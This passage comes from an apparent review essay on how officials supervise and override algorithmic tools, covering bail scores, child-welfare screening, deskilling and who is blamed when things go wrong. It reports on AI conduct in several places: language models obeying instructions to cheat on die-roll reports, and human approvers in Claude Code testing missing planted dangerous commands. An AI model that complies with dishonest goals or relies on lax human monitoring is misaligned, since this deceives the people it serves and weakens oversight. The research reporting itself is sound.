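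Agarwal and colleagues used the first round of results to calculate the best way to divide the work, then tested it in a second round. The best design let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate. Giving people these cases without the estimate worked almost as well. When they replaced the 2024 model in their calculations with a leading model from 2026, the best design still gave people some cases, but the gain over full automation was negligible.

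This is a strong argument for checking less in tasks of this kind, but it applies less easily to a benefits office. The statements came from a database with established answers, and the design works only if the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A confidently wrong answer in an unusual case would go through without a human check. An official may also know something missing from the file, such as why a claimant missed an appointment, and improving the model would not supply that information.

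Medical trials have had mixed results. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists who used AI did 44 percent less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. Less human checking worked better there. But in a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, barely changed their scores on difficult written cases (76 percent with it and 74 percent without), although the model alone scored 92 percent.

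Sánchez suggests that the difference may come from how easy the output is to check. A radiologist can look at the region the software marked, while a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo nearly all the reasoning. The trials did not test this explanation, but it fits the economic model. If it is right, officials will find it harder to check a language model's written assessment of a case than a flag on one wrong income figure.

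### What happens with repeated use

Officials may handle their hundredth case with a tool differently from their first, but most experiments cannot show this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose measuring a habituation effect by comparing people who have had the tool all along with people using it for the first time, and a skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. The paper is about method and does not estimate the size of either effect.

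Some evidence on habituation comes from programmers who supervise language-model agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants still missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 79 percent of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

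An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These groups are very small, and overall people were no better at finding hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. More encouragingly, the share of hidden defects caught rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Feedback, practice, or both may explain the increase.

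Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, can ask the user to approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

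Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work. People may have grown tired as well as used to approving. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that people who approve each step do not examine every one.

Experienced users may supervise differently, not just less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. This could be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if the important errors look unusual, and the hidden defects in the programming experiment did not.

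### Loss of skill

A person who rarely does a task may also become worse at it. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual despite having had little chance to practise. Similarly, a caseworker may have to reassess a disputed claim by hand after years of approving the computer's result.

Researchers have studied this most directly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among patients they examined without the software. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix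 of patients could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used the software and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software, but their results before and after did not differ significantly. The software had not measurably improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it. Together, the two studies do not settle whether routine use damages skill.

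Willingness to make an effort may decline much faster than skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some of whom had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these than people who had worked alone, and gave up more readily. They almost certainly had not forgotten how to do fractions in a single session. The result is better evidence of how people respond to losing help than of lasting harm.

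Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go much further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Their position paper draws on earlier research and proposes remedies but does not measure the decline. The argument is plausible for people who approve long series of actions they barely follow, but the Norwegian trial is a reason not to assume it holds for every skilled worker with a reliable tool.

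In the longer term, Bainbridge worried about operators who never acquire the skill. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and she thought the plants were relying on abilities that later operators would lack. She concluded that the most successful systems, which need a person least often, may require the most spending on training. The same skill gap could appear in the system-level bureaucracies described earlier, where new staff may handle objections without ever having assessed an ordinary claim. An agency that bought its tool to save on staff has little reason to pay for new staff to practice assessing claims.

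## How often do officials override the tool, and do their overrides help?

In most experiments on checking, people assess invented cases and face no blame for mistakes. Officials have real cases, colleagues, records and careers, so they may behave differently. Published override rates range from less than 1 percent in Polish job centres to more than half of one kind of recommendation in an American bail court. We can't tell from either rate alone whether the officials were paying attention.

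### What an override rate can show

Suppose officials in two benefit offices use a tool to help make yes-or-no decisions. Each office makes 1,000 decisions and overrides 30 of the tool's recommendations, so both report an override rate of 3 percent.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 24 (80%) | 3 (3%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 6 (0.6%) | 27 (3%) |
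| Wrong final decisions | 12 | 124 |

Office A has a good tool and officials who catch most of its mistakes. In Office B, officials override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, as if they chose cases at random. Office B would make 100 mistakes instead of 124 if its officials approved every recommendation.

If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and officials override a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones, the override rate is

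e·h + (1 − e)·f

If an agency publishes only the total, all three numbers remain unknown. To tell attentive officials from inattentive ones, we need the gap between *h* and *f*, which is 79 points in Office A and zero in Office B. A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because the tool may be bad or officials may be ignoring a good one.

To measure the gap, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong. This is hard with predictions, because a defendant correctly rated at a 10 percent risk of reoffending may still reoffend. Two tools can also disagree about the same person. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes an Iowa case in which one instrument rated a man a high risk for another sexual offence and a second rated him an average risk. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which a tool malfunctioned, or have compared officials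 who saw a recommendation with officials who did not.

### A fault in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that officials notice a tool's errors comes from a data fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and since August 2016 they have seen the family's risk score, from 1 to 20, while they decide. Some time after the launch, the county found that its database had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the facts that go into the score. The county was open about the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score that workers saw with the score that the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports that the law did not require the county to investigate.

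The tool changed which reports workers investigated, bringing their choices closer to its scores. The share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as its staff can handle. The tool labels the highest-scoring reports "mandatory", though a worker can still drop one with a supervisor's approval. Before the tool existed, workers investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have earned this label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent.

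Workers also overrode the label more often when it was wrong. They dropped 34 percent of all reports that carried it, and 43 percent of those that carried it only because of the fault. They also caught scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. When social workers visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

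The gap between 43 and 34 percent is in the right direction, but workers still followed most of the mistaken labels. They may have been right to follow some of them, since many families with lower scores also need a visit. "Mistaken" here means only that the displayed score differed from the model's intended output, usually slightly, and the intended output could itself have been wrong about the family.

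De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, but could not test, several reasons why the workers did fairly well. The workers heard the call and could still see the correct facts in the county's records. The screen showed a score without an explanation, so they had no summary to rely on instead of the records. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed. That advantage will disappear as the county hires new staff, and the study covers only the tool's first 17 months.

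A similar test comes from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of that research, judges tended to discount a recommendation that was too high but were more likely to go along with a mistakenly low one for a violent offence. Such judges notice errors in one direction better than in the other, which an overall override rate would not show.

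### Bail decisions with and without the score

A low override rate might also mean that officials would have made the same decision without the tool. We can check this using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which shows how often officials' decisions differed from recommendations they had not seen.

The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history. It produces two six-point scores, for the risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, and a separate warning about violent crime. A formula then recommends either a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if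 the case number ended in an even digit. The first analyses cover 1,891 cases.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports in how many cases the decision matched the recommendation. The disagreement rates below come from those counts.

| PSA recommendation | Judge disagreed, PSA not shown | Judge disagreed, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
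| Cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge would have agreed with the tool in 70 percent of cases without seeing it, and showing it added less than six points. The right-hand column alone therefore does not show that the tool determined three quarters of the decisions. The total number of signature bonds was 705 in both groups.

Accuracy did not improve either. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Random assignment helps because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would reoffend after release on a signature bond. If the PSA had helped the judge identify them, fewer of the people released this way would have reoffended. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it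 recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. A language model from 2024 or earlier would also have done worse, though this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

These are interim results from a single county. Wang and Baiocchi also point out a problem with the design. The analyses treat each case separately, but a judge who sees the PSA in half the cases may learn how it works and use that knowledge in the other half. This would make the PSA's influence look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues tested for such an effect and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

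### Which judges override well

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18 percent of the recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

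A judge might override simply out of a wish to release more people, or fewer, than the designers had in mind. Angelova and colleagues did not count this as a mistake. For each judge *j*, they took the share of defendants whom the judge released and calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

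ΔM = M(judge *j*) − M(algorithm at judge *j*'s release rate)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ends. If the judge changes only the cutoff, ΔM is zero. It is positive if the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm does, and negative if the judge ranks them better.

The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody could observe how they would have behaved. To account for them, Angelova and colleagues used the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. For any score cutoff, some judges released nearly everyone below it. The researchers plotted misconduct against the release rate for all the judges, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct expected if everyone below the cutoff had been released.

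On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90 percent of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70 percent did worse than chance. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly, and more of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overreacted to bad news. After a weaker judge heard a case in which someone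 on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Letting only skilled judges override the tool would require identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who were skilled, but their estimates for individuals were generally too imprecise to show which ones were, even though the judges had decided about 600 cases each on average. An ordinary agency would probably find it even harder to identify its skilled decision-makers.

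The judge outperformed the tool in Dane County, but most judges did worse than it in the mid-Atlantic city. The two bail studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error whenever the PSA recommended cash bail for someone who would have behaved well, so a tool whose cutoff was too strict scored badly even if it ranked defendants correctly. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cutoff and compared only the rankings.

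The judges also worked with different information. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family from the defence lawyer. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally used the report to decide before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. An override can add only information that the official has and the tool lacks. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of Texas bail decisions that fitted no simple rule and traced them to errors in the data or to facts missing from it, such as charges in another county.

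### Departures that follow a pattern

Virginia and Kentucky introduced risk scores partly to lock up fewer people. In a brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the tools' effects "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, along with recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The working-paper version also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas growing automation complacency would be expected to make them use the scores more.

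*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when Virginia judges would depart from the tool. Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. Young defendants received more leniency than the tool recommended, because its designers had treated youth as a risk factor, while many judges apparently saw it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that the judges had aims other than preventing reoffending. A judge may think that a young offender deserves a lighter sentence and accept the extra risk, but this would look like a bad override in a study that measures only reoffending.

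In Kentucky, a checklist scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial from 0 to 24, and a pretrial officer could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. About 90 percent of cases fell into these two groups, but judges had previously allowed release without money in only 32 percent of all cases. To follow the recommendation, they would have had to become much more lenient.

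Judges only partly followed the tool's lenient recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 Kentucky cases and found that lenient decisions rose by about half in the low- and moderate-risk groups. If judges had previously been lenient in about a third of these cases, they were still declining the recommendation in roughly half. The number of people released from jail changed much less, perhaps because judges waived money bail for some people who would have paid it. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

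Kentucky judges also applied the recommendation unevenly. Albright found in an earlier paper, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, that the racial gap in detention grew because judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and because individual judges overrode them more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk.

This resembles selective adherence, in which people follow a tool's advice when it matches a stereotype or prior belief and ignore it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, 605 people made a hypothetical personnel decision after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted the advice. They were no more likely to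 follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias in the sense of deferring more to a machine than to a person.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also found no automation bias. It varied whether the advice fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, and people followed the advice more readily when it did. This selective adherence was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

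Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were wary because they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it, and the earlier result may have been a chance finding or may not apply to professionals. The records from Virginia and Kentucky are stronger evidence that officials follow tools selectively, because they concern real decisions, but they do not show whether a judge acted on a stereotype or on a fact missing from the data.

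Overrides can also narrow racial gaps. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites a later study of the Allegheny hotline in which call workers reduced the gap between black and white children that the algorithm alone would have produced.

### Offices where almost nobody overrides

Judges in these American studies often disagreed with the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that risk scores have had modest effects at most. They discuss an earlier review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which pooled 22 studies and found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion seems fair for American judges, who are used to making up their own minds, but figures from three European systems look very different.

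From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Explanations for this included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

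In Spain, police officers answer questions about a woman who has reported domestic violence, and a system called VioGén rates how much danger she is in and therefore how much protection she should get. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95 percent of cases. They could raise the rating but not lower it, so the other 5 percent were all cases in which they thought a woman was in more danger than the system indicated. In Catalan prisons, where the RisCanvi tool estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or be violent, press reports put the rate of disagreement at about 3 percent.

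These numbers don't prove that the officials had stopped thinking, because nobody has published how often the same officials overrode the tool when it was wrong, or how often they would have disagreed without seeing its output. A police officer also fills in the VioGén questionnaire, so an officer who already has a rating in mind may choose answers that produce it, without ever recording an override.

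The Polish override rate, below 1 percent, is the hardest to defend. It could reflect careful checking only if a short questionnaire placed almost every jobseeker in the right group, which seems unlikely given how much people's circumstances vary. The explanations for the low rate also concern the clerks' working conditions more than the quality of the tool.

### What it costs to depart

The clerks who feared their supervisors and the judges who ignored their scores faced very different penalties for departing from a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this difference mathematically. Designers usually treat a recommendation as information that helps an official judge how likely something is. In the model, it can also act as a default, so that being wrong against the tool's advice is worse for the official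 than being wrong with it. Officials then follow the recommendation more than its accuracy justifies.

Albright applies a similar idea to bail. A judge risks public blame for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, but risks little by detaining one, because nobody can find out whether that person would have behaved well. A tool's recommendation can change how much blame the judge expects, and so change the decision, even if the judge's opinion of the defendant stays the same. Suppose that requiring money bail causes the judge 10 units of trouble on average, and that releasing someone who then commits a crime causes 50. The judge will release anyone whose risk is below 20 percent. If the tool recommends release and this halves the trouble from a bad release to 25, the limit rises to 40 percent. If the tool recommends detention and ignoring it doubles the trouble to 100, the limit falls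 to 10 percent.

Kentucky was a good place to test this explanation because the risk scores existed before the recommendations did. If a recommendation only provided information, it should have changed little for judges who already knew the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation itself still raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the score.

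The evidence for the effect is convincing, but the reason for it is less certain. Judges may have felt protected from blame, or they may have wanted to do what the legislature asked. Albright found no direct measure of blame and relies on anecdotes for this part of the argument. In one, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates at the American immigration enforcement agency fell by 50 percent after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

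Recommendations can therefore make officials more lenient or more severe, depending on where the designers set the cutoff. In Kentucky, a cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing, but the state made a political decision to set it at 14.

Formal rules for departing vary considerably in what they require of officials. A Kentucky judge had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval and still dropped a third of the "mandatory" reports. Requiring reasons or approval therefore does not necessarily suppress overrides, but neither study compared officials under different rules, so they cannot show how many more overrides there would have been without the requirement. Departing from the binding federal sentencing guidelines was riskier because it could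 bring an appeal, and judges departed for unusual circumstances in only about a tenth of cases.

Requiring officials to give a reason could also improve the overrides that remain. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, while time pressure and complex tasks made it worse. A useful rule would make officials explain their decisions both when they follow the tool and when they override it. If they have to justify only overrides, the quickest way to finish a case is to agree with the tool, which is especially tempting for a clerk with a long queue.

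Officials may also feel more constrained than the rules require. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers interviewed eight judges who used the PSA. Their training stressed that they kept full discretion, but added that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. One judge took this as a stronger instruction to follow the recommendations than it was. Eight judges are too few to show how common this misunderstanding is, but it would not appear in any written policy.

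Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. One called it "a non-thing". The judges faced no penalty for ignoring it and saw no benefit in using it. Even firm supporters of risk assessment disliked it.

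Pruss blames the judges' non-use of the tool more on the organisation than on their attitudes. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, leaving a screen that showed only the words "Additional Information" for people with a low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The words were a prompt to order a background report, but counties had their own habits about when to order one, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they probably knew more about risk assessment than most. The commission's own first analysis is consistent with their accounts, since it found no effect on sentencing. The high rate of non-use here is very weak evidence about whether judges can spot a bad recommendation.

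McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the tool sometimes withhold its recommendation, so that the official has no default to depart from. This could help most when the tool is unsure and the official is likely to have information the tool lacks. If the agency withheld recommendations at random in a few cases, as Dane County did in half, it would also learn how often its officials would have disagreed with the tool, a benefit McLaughlin and Spiess do not discuss.

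Overrides are harder to measure when the tool is a language model. Wang and Baiocchi propose trials only for tools that recommend one decision, which they note excludes many language models. An official who receives a drafted assessment of a family can accept it, rewrite one sentence, or keep the wording and change the conclusion. Only the last is clearly an override, although a single changed sentence may matter more to the family. To get a meaningful override rate, an agency would have to record the official's own view before showing the draft, or plant errors in some drafts and count how many officials leave in.

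## Who is blamed when a decision made with a tool goes wrong?

Kentucky judges may have followed a tool's lenient recommendations because they expected less blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Whether a tool actually protects an official from blame depends on how the public, the courts and the official's superiors react. It also depends on who else they could hold responsible, because a program cannot resign, pay compensation or answer questions in parliament.

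### Why responsibility is hard to place

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wanted to ask whether each official's act or omission contributed to the result, and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion, because he thought that blaming the head or the whole organisation loses sight of what individuals did. On his approach, several people can be responsible at once. For example, a manager who sets the threshold for a fraud score contributes to every investigation that follows, and can hardly plead ignorance of an error rate that anyone in that position could have asked for.

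Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three obstacles to finding a responsible person: programmers treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards and tested the machine poorly. All four obstacles come from habits and contracts, which people can change.

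Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either of them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

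This argument fits few of the tools that governments use. The rules of a benefits program and the weights of a typical risk score stay the same until somebody changes them. Even when nobody can predict a neural network's output in a particular case, a manager can know that some outputs will be wrong and decide what should happen when they are.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take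 over with unreliable readings, but public accounts focused on their mistakes.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and the company's weak safety culture. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the kind of monitoring job that people do badly. Britain's Horizon scandal is a much clearer injustice, because courts convicted sub-postmasters over losses that existed only in faulty accounting software.

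### Is the gap a choice?

Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist, replied to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), where she argued that a responsibility gap would come from the arrangements people make around a technology, not from its complexity. The law already makes employers pay for their employees' negligence and manufacturers pay for defective products, without proof that the employer or manufacturer was personally at fault. A legislature could treat an agency that adopts a decision tool the same way.

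Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

Johnson's reply is convincing about compensation, but it does not settle who deserves blame, which was Matthias's concern. Victims may also be paid without getting an explanation. An agency can settle a claim with public money while the manager who chose the tool answers no questions and the tool stays in use. Victims also need a court that will hear their case, and governments are immune from many kinds of claim.

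Someone therefore has to decide in advance who is responsible for what. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a person who reviews a system's outputs gets involved too late to be responsible for its aims. He proposes that legislators and agencies set rules before deployment for what the system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act without a person and when it must shut down. Vendors would have to follow these rules to win a contract. This would make it easier to distinguish a badly calibrated tool, which is an administrative failure, from a bad choice between fairness and efficiency, for which an elected leader should be responsible.

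Adding a reviewer without real authority could make things worse. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, warn that untrained overseers give a system false legitimacy. They also describe "moral outsourcing", in which developers and agencies deflect responsibility by talking about a tool as if it were the one that acted.

### Does the public accept the excuse?

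Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran the best direct test, reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024). In two survey experiments on three representative American samples, they asked people how much they blamed a judge who had received advice from an algorithm. On average, the advice did not significantly change how much people blamed the judge, whether the judge followed or rejected it. The effect of advice from an algorithm also did not differ from that of advice from other sources.

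Some respondents differed from the average. People who generally trusted elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. Respondents also blamed a judge more for agreeing with the algorithm when they thought this meant giving up a judge's responsibility. An official who follows a tool to avoid blame may therefore gain nothing with the public as a whole. But the official may care more about the reactions of a supervisor or a local newspaper, which the experiments did not test.

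Jurors might be more forgiving of professionals who follow a tool's advice, especially when it recommends what a careful professional would have done anyway. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had suffered harm. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, doctors who followed the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not give similar protection.

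Decision-makers may be better protected from blame when they hand the whole decision to a tool than when they only take its advice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated a harmful decision to a machine rather than to another person. A judge who receives advice still visibly makes the decision, so this result conflicts with the finding on judges less than it seems to.

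People still blame the humans involved when an AI system makes a harmful decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies in which 1,153 participants read about such decisions. Greater harm and unfairness made participants blame the designers and users more, but had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Whether the system could explain its decision did not affect how much they blamed any of the three. The systems in these studies made the decisions themselves, so the findings may not apply when a tool only gives an official a recommendation.

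*Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Awad and colleagues, provides some experimental support for the moral crumple zone. Participants read about fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. A public that reacts this way would put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their part of the problem.

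### Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

Before anyone assigns blame, a tool could also make it easier for people to do something they know is wrong. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money if they reported a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, while others instructed a machine that reported it for them.

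| How the number was reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported it | about 95% |
| The participant gave the machine an explicit rule for each roll | about 75% |
| The participant chose a goal for the machine, between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

The large fall in honesty came when people could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. The effect was similar whether they chose to delegate or had to. The participants were anonymous and were cheating an experimenter out of small sums, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an official would cheat a claimant. Still, their situation resembles that of a manager who can tell a vendor to maximise the amount of fraud detected without ever telling anyone to accuse innocent people.

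The studies also compared human agents with language models. When participants told them in writing to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, about 40 percent of the human agents obeyed, even though refusing cost them money, compared with more than 90 percent for the models. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

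### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The military was using AI at the time, and many commentators have blamed AI for the strike. The public evidence supports some parts of that account much better than others.

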